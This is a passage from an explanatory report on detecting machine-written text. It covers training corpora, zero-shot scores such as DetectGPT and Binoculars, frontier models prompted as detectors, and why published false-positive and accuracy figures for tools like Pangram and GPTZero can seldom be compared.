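A developer with more money can cover more combinations of prompt, language and model. Six kinds of prompt in seven languages would multiply the estimate of $729 to $2,386 by 42, to between about $31,000 and $100,000, and each new model would add to the cost. But the developer still has to know which prompts to include. Quaremba and colleagues could ask Wikipedia editors, whereas the prompts that students or reviewers type are mostly seen only by them and the company that runs the model.

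### Languages other than English

About 102,000 of M4's 147,000 pairs are in English, which leaves 45,000 for the other six languages. According to Shamardina and colleagues, Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian, Russian and Urdu each had 3,000 human texts and 6,000 machine texts from two models in M4, all in a single domain. A Bulgarian set had 4,912 texts of each kind, also from one domain. A detector trained on such a set can easily learn patterns that are specific to the domain and don't hold for the language as a whole.

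Language coverage is improving, with 2026 papers on Hindi, Telugu and Tamil (*IndicDetect*), Hindi (*TRIDENT and SHAKTI*) and Kazakh (*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*). Machine text in these languages is cheap to generate, but suitable human text can be scarce. For *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba and colleagues wanted 2,700 human texts for every task and language, but they had only 1,185 for the rewriting task in Vietnamese and could test whole paragraphs only in English. Paying people to write or collect more costs far more per text than generating text with a language model.

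### Private corpora and providers' filters

Detector companies have much larger training sets than most university researchers do, and Pangram's includes its synthetic mirrors. University researchers cannot train on these private sets or check whether a public test text is already in them.

AI companies' efforts to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's output, can also interfere with the supply of text. According to the cloud-cost company Finout, Anthropic runs a filter on Claude Fable 5 to detect distillation, and when it is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic notifies the user, and this filter and two others together affect fewer than 5% of sessions. Training a detector is not distillation in the usual sense, but thousands of similar requests for prose could look like it. A researcher who overlooks the notices would label Opus 4.8's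 text as Fable 5's. This mislabeling does little harm to a detector that only separates human from machine text, but it would spoil a test of transfer between the two models.

### Machine text among the human texts

Text posted under a person's name since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may be the work of a language model. Quaremba and colleagues cite an estimate by Brooks and colleagues (2024) that roughly 5% of new Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated. Such estimates are uncertain because they depend on some method of recognising machine text.

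Even if only 5% of a supposedly human collection were machine-written, a detector tuned on it could miss most machine text. Suppose a detector separates human and machine text perfectly, and its developer sets the threshold on such a collection. The detector flags the machine-written 5%, so its false positive rate (FPR) appears to be 5% when it is really zero. To bring the apparent FPR down to 1%, the developer has to raise the threshold until only a fifth of the hidden machine texts score above it. If those texts resemble other machine text, the detector will then catch only about 20% of machine text in use.

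Unnoticed machine-written text would harm the search for hard negatives even more, because that search collects supposedly human texts that a classifier flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 such texts are machine-written, and a classifier flags all 50 along with 2.3% of the human texts, about the rate of Emi and Spero's starting classifier. The hard negatives would then be 50 machine-written texts and 22 human ones, so about 70% of them would train the next classifier to treat machine writing as human.

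Emi and Spero avoided this by using only documents from 2021 or earlier. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, used scientific preprints only from before 2023. Yang and colleagues kept only answers posted before 2020 on the Chinese forum Zhihu, which reduced their pool from 50,000 to 25,833. Their news stories date from 2005 to 2011.

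Old text can safely be labelled human-written, but it is increasingly unlike what people write now. Subjects change, and so do writing habits, partly because people pick up phrases from the language models they use. A detection threshold set on news from 2011 may wrongly flag more than the intended share of human-written essays from 2026.

A developer could pay people to write new texts under supervision, but measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within about 10% takes some 100,000 human texts. At an assumed $10 per supervised essay, these would cost $1 million, over 400 times as much as the 120,000 machine texts in the estimate with reasoning.

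## Detectors that need no labelled training text

If a detector could work without labelled machine text, the cost of new corpora and the delay after each model release would matter much less. Researchers have tried two ways of building one. The older computes a score from the probabilities that existing language models assign to a text's tokens. The newer prompts a leading commercial model to judge who wrote the text.

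### Predictability as a signal

Machine text tends to be more predictable than human text, even to a model that did not write it. The simplest score is log-perplexity, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens in a text. A low value suggests machine writing.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, measured how a text's probability changes when someone rewords it. They masked random two-word spans until they had covered 15% of the words, had the language model T5 fill the gaps, and repeated this 100 times for each text. The score is

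d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

where x is the original text, x′ stands for the reworded versions and p is the probability under the suspected source model. A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so most rewordings lower it. Rewording a human text can raise or lower the probability. If a text has a log-probability of −120 and its rewordings average −135, d is 15, which points to a machine. If the two values are −150 and −151, d is only 1.

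DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no labelled training text. But DetectGPT needs the probabilities that the source model assigns to the text. Someone checking an essay rarely knows which model might have written it, and ChatGPT did not give users these probabilities.

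*Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the source model with 23 other open models, from 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters. With the rewording test, the smallest version of the model OPT, with 125 million parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on GPT-4 text, and the 6.7-billion version reached 0.71. The paper's explanation is that a model assigns higher probability to text from models of its own size or larger than to human text, but not to text from smaller models, so a small model can recognise output from a wider range of sources. The advantage depends on the test, however. With plain log-probability, the two versions of OPT tied at 0.94 on GPT-4 text, and the large one fell behind mainly on text from small models.

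### The Binoculars score

Predictability also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, illustrate this with a few sentences that GPT-4 wrote about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. A detector does not see the prompt, so the combination of words looks improbable and the text seems human. Binoculars corrects for this by dividing the log-perplexity by the surprise that a language model's own choices would cause in the same context:

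B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ ln q(actual token)

log-cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

L is the number of tokens, and p and q are the next-token probabilities of two similar models that share a vocabulary. The outer sums run over the positions in the text, and the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In the default setting, p comes from the open model Falcon-7B and q from Falcon-7B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions. The general formula in the paper takes the numerator from the first model, but the default setting takes it from the second. The log-cross-perplexity is the average surprise of tokens chosen by Falcon-7B, measured with Falcon-7B-Instruct's probabilities. People usually make more surprising choices than that, so a low B suggests that a machine wrote the text.

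This invented example uses the sentences "The soup was cold" and "The soup was sulking" and assumes that only three words are possible at each step. The probabilities in each cell are in the same order as the words listed.

| Context | Possible next words | p | q | Expected surprise | Surprise of the actual word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | soup, waiter, bill | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.12 | soup: 1.61 |
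| The soup | was, tasted, arrived | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.85 | was: 0.22 |
| The soup was | cold, hot, sulking | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | cold: 0.51, sulking: 2.30 |
| Average | | | | 0.98 | 0.78 with "cold", 1.38 with "sulking" |

In the last row of words, for example, the expected surprise is 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.97. "The soup was cold" scores 0.78 / 0.98 = 0.80, and "The soup was sulking" scores 1.38 / 0.98 = 1.41. Hans and colleagues use a threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars would label the first sentence machine-written and the second human. A reliable verdict requires far more than three tokens.

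The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, but its Binoculars score was 0.73. This implies a log-cross-perplexity of about 3.0 (2.20 / 0.73). With such an odd subject, the words Falcon predicted were even more surprising than the ones GPT-4 wrote.

Binoculars caught over 90% of the news, fiction and student essays written by ChatGPT (versions of GPT-3.5) at a false positive rate of 0.01%. With a threshold set on separate reference data, it also caught about 90% of GPT-4's answers in a large instruction dataset. However, it flagged three of 11 famous texts as machine-written, including the US Constitution, because text that a model has memorised is highly predictable to it. It also missed much of the machine text in languages such as Urdu, which were rare in Falcon's training data.

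### Binoculars on newer models

David compared Binoculars with supervised RoBERTa detectors, each trained on text from the model it was tested on. The table gives the results for OpenAI models, with TPRs at an FPR of 1%.

| Domain | Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Supervised, TPR | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Academic | Binoculars, TPR | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
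| Academic | Binoculars, AUROC | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| News | Supervised, TPR | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| News | Binoculars, TPR | 41% | 1% | 9% | 11% |
| News | Binoculars, AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Fiction | Supervised, TPR | 97% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Fiction | Binoculars, TPR | 99% | 40% | 27% | 30% |
| Fiction | Binoculars, AUROC | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Binoculars detected almost none of the academic text by the three newer models, although its AUROC on that text was between 0.80 and 0.93. This is possible because AUROC averages the TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, and the interval from 0% to 1% is only a hundredth of that range.

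An AUROC of 0.93 with a TPR of zero at an FPR of 1% suggests that the machine scores lie in a much narrower band than the human scores. If both followed bell curves of the same width, that AUROC would imply a TPR of about 41% at the same FPR. For example, suppose that higher scores mean more machine-like text, that human scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that machine scores have an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The AUROC is still 0.93, but the top 1% of human texts score above 2.33, and almost no machine texts do. To catch half the machine texts, the threshold must be lowered to 1.5, where the detector flags 6.7% of the human texts.

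Like the Constitution, some human academic texts may score as extremely machine-like because Falcon was trained on them or on many similar texts. David's thresholds are also based on few human texts, at most about 20 per domain for GPT-4o and three or four for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. A few unusual articles could therefore have lowered the TPR, though this is unlikely for all three models at once.

Binoculars detected 49% of Claude 3 Opus's academic text, but only 5% to 11% of the academic text from three later Anthropic models. It detected more of the models' fiction, between 62% and 94%. David suggests that newer models write text whose statistics are closer to those of human writing. This can be true only of the kind of statistics Binoculars uses, because the supervised detectors reliably detected the same texts.

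The comparison favours the supervised detectors, since they had seen labelled text from the same model they were tested on. But even David's detector trained only on GPT-3.5 caught at least 22% of the text by each of the three newer OpenAI models, while Binoculars, averaged over the three domains, caught between 12% and 14%. Tufts, Zhao and Li, in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and five other detectors on domains and models that were new to the detectors, and also found poor TPR at a fixed FPR.

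### Asking a language model who wrote the text

Asking a chatbot whether a text was machine-written worked badly for years. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs asked a series of models for a one-word verdict on the same 100 examples. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, about chance, and GPT-4.1 was right 71% of the time. By early 2026, GPT and Claude models were above 90%.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues measured the same rise on a much larger scale in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). They gave 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, one document at a time with a fixed prompt and no tools, reference texts or web access. Each model had to list its evidence and then estimate, from 0 to 1, what share of the prose, and separately of the ideas, came from AI. A share of at least 0.5 counted as AI. On a sample of 860 documents,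 average accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o, 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The study also tested ten of the models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction. The table gives results for five of them and for Pangram 4.1. Two of the study's authors work for Pangram Labs and Google DeepMind, whose systems are among those tested.

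| Detector | FPR on English human texts | Fully AI texts caught | Texts with human ideas and AI prose caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.09% | 95.4% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 93.4% | 62.5% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 0.00% | 96.7% | Not scored |

The best prompted models match the commercial detector on fully machine-written text. Scores in the last column are lower partly because any text that a model has edited is counted as AI prose. In one collection, the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram's definition requires more editing than that, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts. The three leading models in the table identified whose ideas a text contains with 89% to 90% accuracy, compared with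 87% for IdeaLens, a supervised detector built for that task.

Prompted models also seem to separate human from AI text more cleanly than Binoculars at low false positive rates. When Desai and colleagues raised the false positive rate allowed for GPT-6.1 Sol from 0.10% to 1%, the share of all AI prose it caught rose only from 93.5% to 95.3%, so its good result does not depend on the exact threshold.

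### Recognising the exact source model

In a separate experiment, Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked five models to name the source of each text. The three best, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the other eight developers, even Fable 5.2 was right for only 35% of the texts.

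Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 were better at naming the exact model that wrote a text when that model had been public for longer. Opus 5.5 identified about half of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025 and none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 identified 64% of the texts by the three older models but only one of 1,792 texts by the 2026 models, usually naming an older model from the same developer instead.

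This pattern fits the idea that a model recognises another model's style from examples in its training data. Text by a new model, and discussion of it, take time to spread across the web and reach the next training run, so prompted detectors face the same delay after a release as corpus makers. The delay matters much less when the task is only to separate human from machine writing, because a new model usually resembles its predecessors. Opus 5.5 even correctly named the developers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both released after it.

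Similar writing styles can also cause text to be attributed to the wrong model. The three best models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused both companies of training their models on Claude's output, which could explain the shared style. These errors don't matter if the goal is only to detect whether a machine wrote the text.

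### What these detectors still owe to training data

All of these detectors still depend on some training data. Binoculars uses two language models trained on large amounts of web text, and setting its threshold requires texts of known origin. Its poor results in Urdu and on text from newer models suggest that the two models' training data limit what it can detect.

Commercial models have learned from far more text, and much of it is now machine-written. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated 31.1% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026, and they think exposure to such text probably improves detection. Some of it is informally labelled, as when people post a chatbot's answer and name the chatbot. The AI developer therefore already has examples that a detector's maker would otherwise have to generate.

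Labelled texts also helped to choose the prompt. In tests on about 5,500 documents, Desai and colleagues replaced a bare question with a structured prompt that asks for evidence first. The rate at which GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly attributed human ideas to AI fell from 22.9% to 2.2%. Accuracy on prose rose only slightly, from 88.3% to 89.8%.

The models' training data may have included the public test collections and their labels. To check, Desai and colleagues tested the models on 200 stories that appeared after that data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after all the models' releases, the models' verdicts matched Pangram's for 93% to 98%. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows who wrote the articles and Pangram can be wrong. Two hundred stories are also too few to show how accurate the models would be after a change in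 style as large as that of Meta's Muse-Glimmer, most of whose rewrites Pangram missed.

A model can also take shortcuts that fail on particular texts. Opus 5.5 sometimes gave an early date in a text as a reason to call it human. On machine-written texts with human ideas, its accuracy on the prose was 35.4% when it gave this reason and 80.3% when it did not. But dates rarely decided the verdict. After Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the three leading models in the table each changed at most four verdicts on prose and four on ideas. Running the same prompt again on the unchanged documents changed at least as many.

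### Very low false positive rates and cost

The FPR of 0.01% for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from one wrongly flagged document among 9,687. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.05%, and Pangram's zero errors are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, so the data can't show which of the two has the lower true rate.

The choice of human texts matters even more. Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 of their 11,689 human documents from this calculation, mostly because they suspected that some of the non-English ones were machine-translated. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about 1% of the full set, ten times its rate on the English documents they kept, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged about 0.3%. Many of the extra flags may be correct if those texts were machine-translated; otherwise, the models wrongly flag human text far more often outside English. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent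 news articles that Pangram labelled human, and some of those flags may also be correct.

At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents averaging 751 words, compared with about $93 for Gemini 4 Carbon and $376 for Pangram 4.1. Desai and colleagues did not run Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on their sample, on the full collection because of the expense.

Checking a single essay with GPT-6.1 Sol costs a few cents at most, but measuring an FPR of 0.01% requires a million human texts. At the prices above, checking them would cost about $27,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $93,000 with Gemini 4 Carbon. Each measurement would apply to only one version of one model with one prompt, and the developer may replace that version within months.

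## Why published accuracy figures can seldom be compared

*DeBERTa-Sentinel* reports an F1 of 0.976 for a new detector and concludes that it substantially outperforms commercial ones. The paper takes the commercial detectors' results from earlier studies, which tested them on different texts, so the texts alone could account for the difference in scores.

F1 changes with the share of machine-written texts in a test set, even if the texts are equally hard to classify. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% has an F1 for the machine class of 0.95 when half the texts are machine-written, 0.97 when 80% are and 0.79 when 10% are. AUROC and the TPR at a fixed FPR don't depend on this share, although a detector with a high AUROC can still have a low TPR at low FPRs.

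### Different texts

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the free detector RADAR caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news stories but only 0.4% of its film reviews. RADAR's average score therefore depends heavily on the proportion of film reviews in the test.

False positive rates also vary with the kind of writing. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 human passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of the 165 fiction passages, but 3 of the 330 blog and scientific passages.

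Language can matter even more. Pangram 4, which its maker says catches 99.66% of AI text, caught 70.8% of the machine texts in the non-English benchmark used in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* reports that one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh and had an AUROC of 0.292, which is worse than guessing.

Text length also varies between tests. Epoch AI's passages had about 500 words, while other researchers have used abstracts as short as 25 words. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram largely maintained its performance on passages of fewer than 50 words, whereas GPTZero and Originality.ai were unsuitable.

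### Different thresholds

A score of 0.5 means something different for each detector. *Who Writes What* (2025) lists how many of RAID's human-written texts several free detectors flag at each of four thresholds.

| Detector | Threshold 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% |
| LLMDet | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
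| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT text | 21.6% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A study that applied a threshold of 0.5 to all five detectors would make GLTR look useless and Binoculars look flawless. The table doesn't support either conclusion, because it omits the share of machine text that each detector catches at that threshold.

Researchers also disagree about a detector's standard threshold. Hans and colleagues flagged texts with a Binoculars score below 0.901. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares seven detectors at their usual thresholds and uses 0.85 for Binoculars, which therefore flags fewer AI and human texts. Pangram scored highest in that comparison (0.982), ahead of GPTZero (0.909) and Originality.ai (0.897). Originality.ai caught more AI text than its rank suggests, but it also flagged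 more human text.

It is hard to convert a result from one threshold to another. OpenAI's 2023 classifier, since withdrawn, caught 26% of machine texts at an FPR of 9%, whereas Dugan and colleagues report RAID results at an FPR of 5%. If the classifier's scores for human and machine texts followed bell curves of equal width, it would have caught about 17% at an FPR of 5% and about 5% at an FPR of 1%. These estimates still can't be ranked against the RAID results, because OpenAI tested the classifier on different texts.

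### The same texts with two different winners

Jabarian and Imas compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa detector. They collected 1,992 human passages from six genres, including news, reviews and résumés, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write counterparts. They first set each detector's threshold to maximize Youden's J, as Yang and colleagues did for Chinese text.

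They also compared the detectors' TPR under a policy cap, the highest FPR that the detector's user will tolerate. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without losing its ability to detect AI text.

A 0.5% cap on false positives allows at most nine errors among 1,992 human passages. If the genres were equally represented, each had 332 passages, so the same cap applied to one genre would allow only one error.

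GPTZero disputed the ranking, saying that Jabarian and Imas should have used its detector's probability for the whole document instead of an average of scores for single sentences. The company scored the texts again and published the results.

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 1 | 52 | 99.5% |
| Pangram | 1 | 85 | 99.1% |
| Originality.ai | 2 | 1,369 | 85.0% |

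The objection about the output may be correct, but GPTZero also changed other things. It ran a December 2025 version of its detector, while Pangram's labels appear to date from the original study. It used each detector's own labels instead of Jabarian and Imas's thresholds, and counted four of GPTZero's five labels as AI, including "Lightly edited by AI". For Originality.ai, it had results for only some of the texts. GPTZero's lead over Pangram is 33 texts out of 9,960, and any of these choices could have produced it.

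### Texts that are partly machine-written

Many commercial detectors now have labels between "human" and "AI", and a detector's measured accuracy depends on how researchers count them. Epoch AI counted only a clear "AI" verdict as a detection. If it had also counted "Mixed" verdicts, Pangram's miss rate on AI passages written in a particular author's style would have fallen from 10.1% to 6.1%.

The same choice increases errors on human texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both had a very low FPR when only the "AI" label counted. Also counting GPTZero's "Mixed" label and low-confidence verdicts raised its FPR tenfold. Counting Pangram's "Mixed" label raised its FPR sharply too.

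The scores behind the labels can be misleading too. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, Pangram 4 calculates its assistance score as

P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

A text that is certainly AI-assisted scores 0.5, the same as one that is equally likely to be fully human-written or fully AI-generated. A researcher who applies a threshold of 0.5 would treat the two texts alike.

Averages over several kinds of text are also hard to compare when they cover different categories. Desai and colleagues give Pangram 4.1 an average accuracy of 97.6%, but that average leaves out the hardest category, AI prose with human ideas, which the averages for the prompted models include.

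### Detectors that change, and test texts they have seen

A published accuracy figure applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. Pangram announced version 3.0 in December 2025, and Desai and colleagues were testing version 4.1 less than a year later. Epoch AI warns that companies can update their detectors without notice, so it lists the exact versions it used in June 2026. GPTZero says its website and programming interface always run the latest version, so someone who repeats an older test may get a different result from the same texts.

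The detector may also have learned from the test texts or from similar ones. Outsiders can't check GPTZero's statement that it trains on collections of every kind of writing in the Jabarian and Imas data, though not explicitly on that data set.

Two sets of results on the RAID benchmark suggest how much it helps a detector to have trained on the kinds of text in the test. In *RAID*, Dugan and colleagues tested 12 ready-made detectors, the best of which caught 85.0% of unaltered machine texts at an FPR of 5%. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, the report of a competition on the same benchmark, describes several detectors that caught over 99% at the same FPR. Because the competitors could train on text from every domain and source model in the test, their results don't measure how well a detector transfers to a new model, though they are valid for that task.

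### What an error-free test can show

An error-free test rules out high false positive rates, but it cannot prove that the rate is zero. If the true FPR is p, the chance that a detector wrongly flags none of n independent human texts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest FPR that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, so by the statistical rule of three, their false positive rates on such text are probably below 3/495, or about 0.6%. This limit assumes that the passages are independent, but Epoch AI took five from each author. If a detector tended to flag either all of an author's passages or none, the test would contain only 99 independent cases and the limit would be about 3%.

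Pangram claims a much lower FPR of 0.0041% for its fourth version. To show with an error-free test that the FPR is no higher than that, a researcher would need 3/0.000041, or about 73,200, human texts. If the FPR is exactly 0.0041%, the detector would make three errors on average in such a test and would make none only one time in 20. Measuring the rate to within about 20% with 95% confidence would take some 2.3 million human texts.

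Few outsiders can afford this. Desai and colleagues report that Pangram 4.1 costs $376 per 1,000 documents, so checking 73,200 documents would cost about $27,500. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used Pangram 4 on only a sample of its older web pages because the company charges by the word.

### Companies' claims and outside tests

According to eesel AI, Pangram ran its detector on 1,000,000 English texts from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and gives a 95% interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050% for its false positive rate. A rate of 0.0041% corresponds to 41 errors, for which the usual calculation gives a wider interval, from about 0.0029% to 0.0056%. Even the wider interval spans less than a factor of two, but it applies only to web text.

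Pangram's own figures also vary. The company had earlier advertised an FPR of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), based on tens of millions of documents. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that version 4 has 14 times fewer false positives than its predecessor, which implies an FPR of about 0.06% for the predecessor. That is nearly six times the advertised rate, perhaps because the company used harder texts or the two figures belong to different versions.

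Competitors and independent researchers have also tested Pangram. GPTZero's own benchmark includes Pangram 3.2 and ranks GPTZero's detector first. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* (Reagle) tested Pangram on 278 texts students wrote before ChatGPT's release. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on published scientific abstracts. The last column of the table gives the rule-of-three limit for tests without errors.

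| Tested by | Version | Human texts | FPR | Machine texts caught | Highest likely FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 3.2 | Four domains | 0.10% | 95.7% | – |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 | 0% | 97.4% of new abstracts | 1.0% |
| Reagle | Not stated | 278 student texts | 0% | Not tested | 1.1% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 495 passages | 0% | All 297 from simple prompts | 0.6% |
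| Pangram | 4 | 1,000,000 web texts | 0.0041% | 99.66% | – |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 20,100 web pages | 0.01% | 70.8% of non-English texts | – |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 9,687 documents | 0% | 96.7% | 0.03% |

The outside tests are all consistent with Pangram's claimed false positive rate, but they are too small to confirm it. In the test on web pages, that rate would produce 0.8 false positives on average. The researchers found two, but a detector with the claimed rate would produce two or more about one time in five.

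The tests differ more in the share of machine text caught, which ranges from 70.8% to 100%, mostly because the texts differ. Epoch AI prompted three leading models with a few words, whereas the 70.8% figure is for text in languages other than English.

GPTZero's results vary in the same way. The company reports an FPR of 0.08% and a recall (TPR) of 99.6%. In Epoch AI's test, the detector flagged no human passages and missed 2 of the 297 AI passages generated from simple prompts. But Karr and colleagues found that GPTZero missed about 15% of the abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had written from the full article, while Pangram missed under 3%. They used only one source model, and the abstracts were short.

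The University of Florida (2026) describes a test in which researchers had language models write copies of about 6,000 computer security papers from before ChatGPT. Only two of the five most popular commercial detectors performed well on both the originals and the copies.

### When a flagged text may not be an error

Karr and colleagues compared the companies' claims with measurements of their own. Pangram claims that version 3.0 is 99.98% accurate on AI-generated text and produces almost no false positives. Of 336 abstracts published between 2023 and 2025, Pangram 3.2 flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The researchers call these results inconsistent with false positive rates below 1%.

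These abstracts can't support that conclusion, because their authors may have used a language model. Karr and colleagues acknowledge this and call the figures flag rates instead of false positive rates. Neither detector made an error on abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed.

The results by subject make real AI use a likely explanation. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent abstracts in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. If the style of theology or political science caused false flags, Pangram should also have flagged some of the older abstracts in these fields, but it flagged none of 152. Human writing may have changed since then, though, so some of the recent flags could still be wrong.

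Karr and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the rewritten recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Pangram is the better detector if any machine rewriting counts as AI text, but it wrongly flags more abstracts if authors are allowed to use a model to improve their wording. The accuracy of both detectors therefore depends on a rule that the university has to set.

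### RAID, DetectRL and what a shared benchmark fixes

A shared benchmark lets researchers run every detector on the same texts and compute results in the same way. For *RAID*, Dugan and colleagues had 11 source models respond to prompts based on human texts from eight domains, under up to four sampling settings. They then looked for the threshold that gave each detector an FPR of 5%, but some detectors could not reach a low FPR at any threshold. The lowest they found for ZeroGPT was 16.9%, so its score in the results table isn't comparable with the others.

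The results below leave out the benchmark's altered texts. The first column of figures comes from Dugan and colleagues. The other two columns average their results separately for the six chat models and the five other models, with the same weights as the overall figure.

| Detector | All 11 source models | Six chat models | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 85.0% | 90% | 79% |
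| Binoculars | 79.6% | 90% | 68% |
| Winston | 71.0% | 92% | 47% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 92% | 37% |

GPTZero has the lowest overall score of the four, yet it ties for the highest on chat models, the kind students and most other writers use. It ranks low because of its scores on text from models such as GPT-2 and the base versions of Mistral and MPT. Even on a shared benchmark, the overall ranking depends on the mix of source models, so readers need the results for each model.

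Companies can add newer detectors to RAID's public leaderboard. According to RAID's code repository, a developer runs the detector on test texts whose labels are secret and submits the scores, and a program computes the results. Developers also state whether they trained on RAID, and the leaderboard separates the two groups. No independent party runs the detector, so the leaderboard cannot show whether the submitted version is the one customers use.

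Some commercial detectors are on the leaderboard. GPTZero says it is well ahead of every competitor except SpeedAI on unaltered texts, and treats the TPR at an FPR of 1% as the most important measure. Pangram Labs instead reports an FPR of 0.01%, a false negative rate of 0.93% and an accuracy of 99.26% for version 3.3 on a random sample of 66,855 RAID texts. These figures imply that about a fifth of the texts were human-written, so the FPR corresponds to one or two human texts wrongly flagged as AI-generated.

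RAID's source models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, so a high rank is weak evidence of how well a detector works on text from current models. Dugan and colleagues foresaw this and planned occasional updates. They also expected developers to specialise in whatever the benchmark tests, even without training on its texts. According to Penn Engineering, Originality.ai was using RAID to find weaknesses in its detector soon after the data came out.

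*DetectRL* (2024) has a similar purpose but puts more weight on realistic conditions. It uses human texts from domains where misuse is a particular risk, machine texts from popular models, and a wide range of text lengths. It also provides a procedure for producing new test data, which could keep the benchmark current. However, scores on the old and new texts would not be comparable, so developers would have to rerun every detector after each update.

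### NIST's evaluation

The US standards agency NIST has tested detectors on texts whose labels the participants did not know. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which some teams submitted AI-written summaries of news articles, each at most 250 words long, and others submitted detectors. NIST added summaries by people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Round | Human summaries | Machine summaries | Detector teams | Submissions | Highest likely FPR after no errors |
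|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 64 | 11 | 50 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 430 | 8 | 137 | 3.0% |
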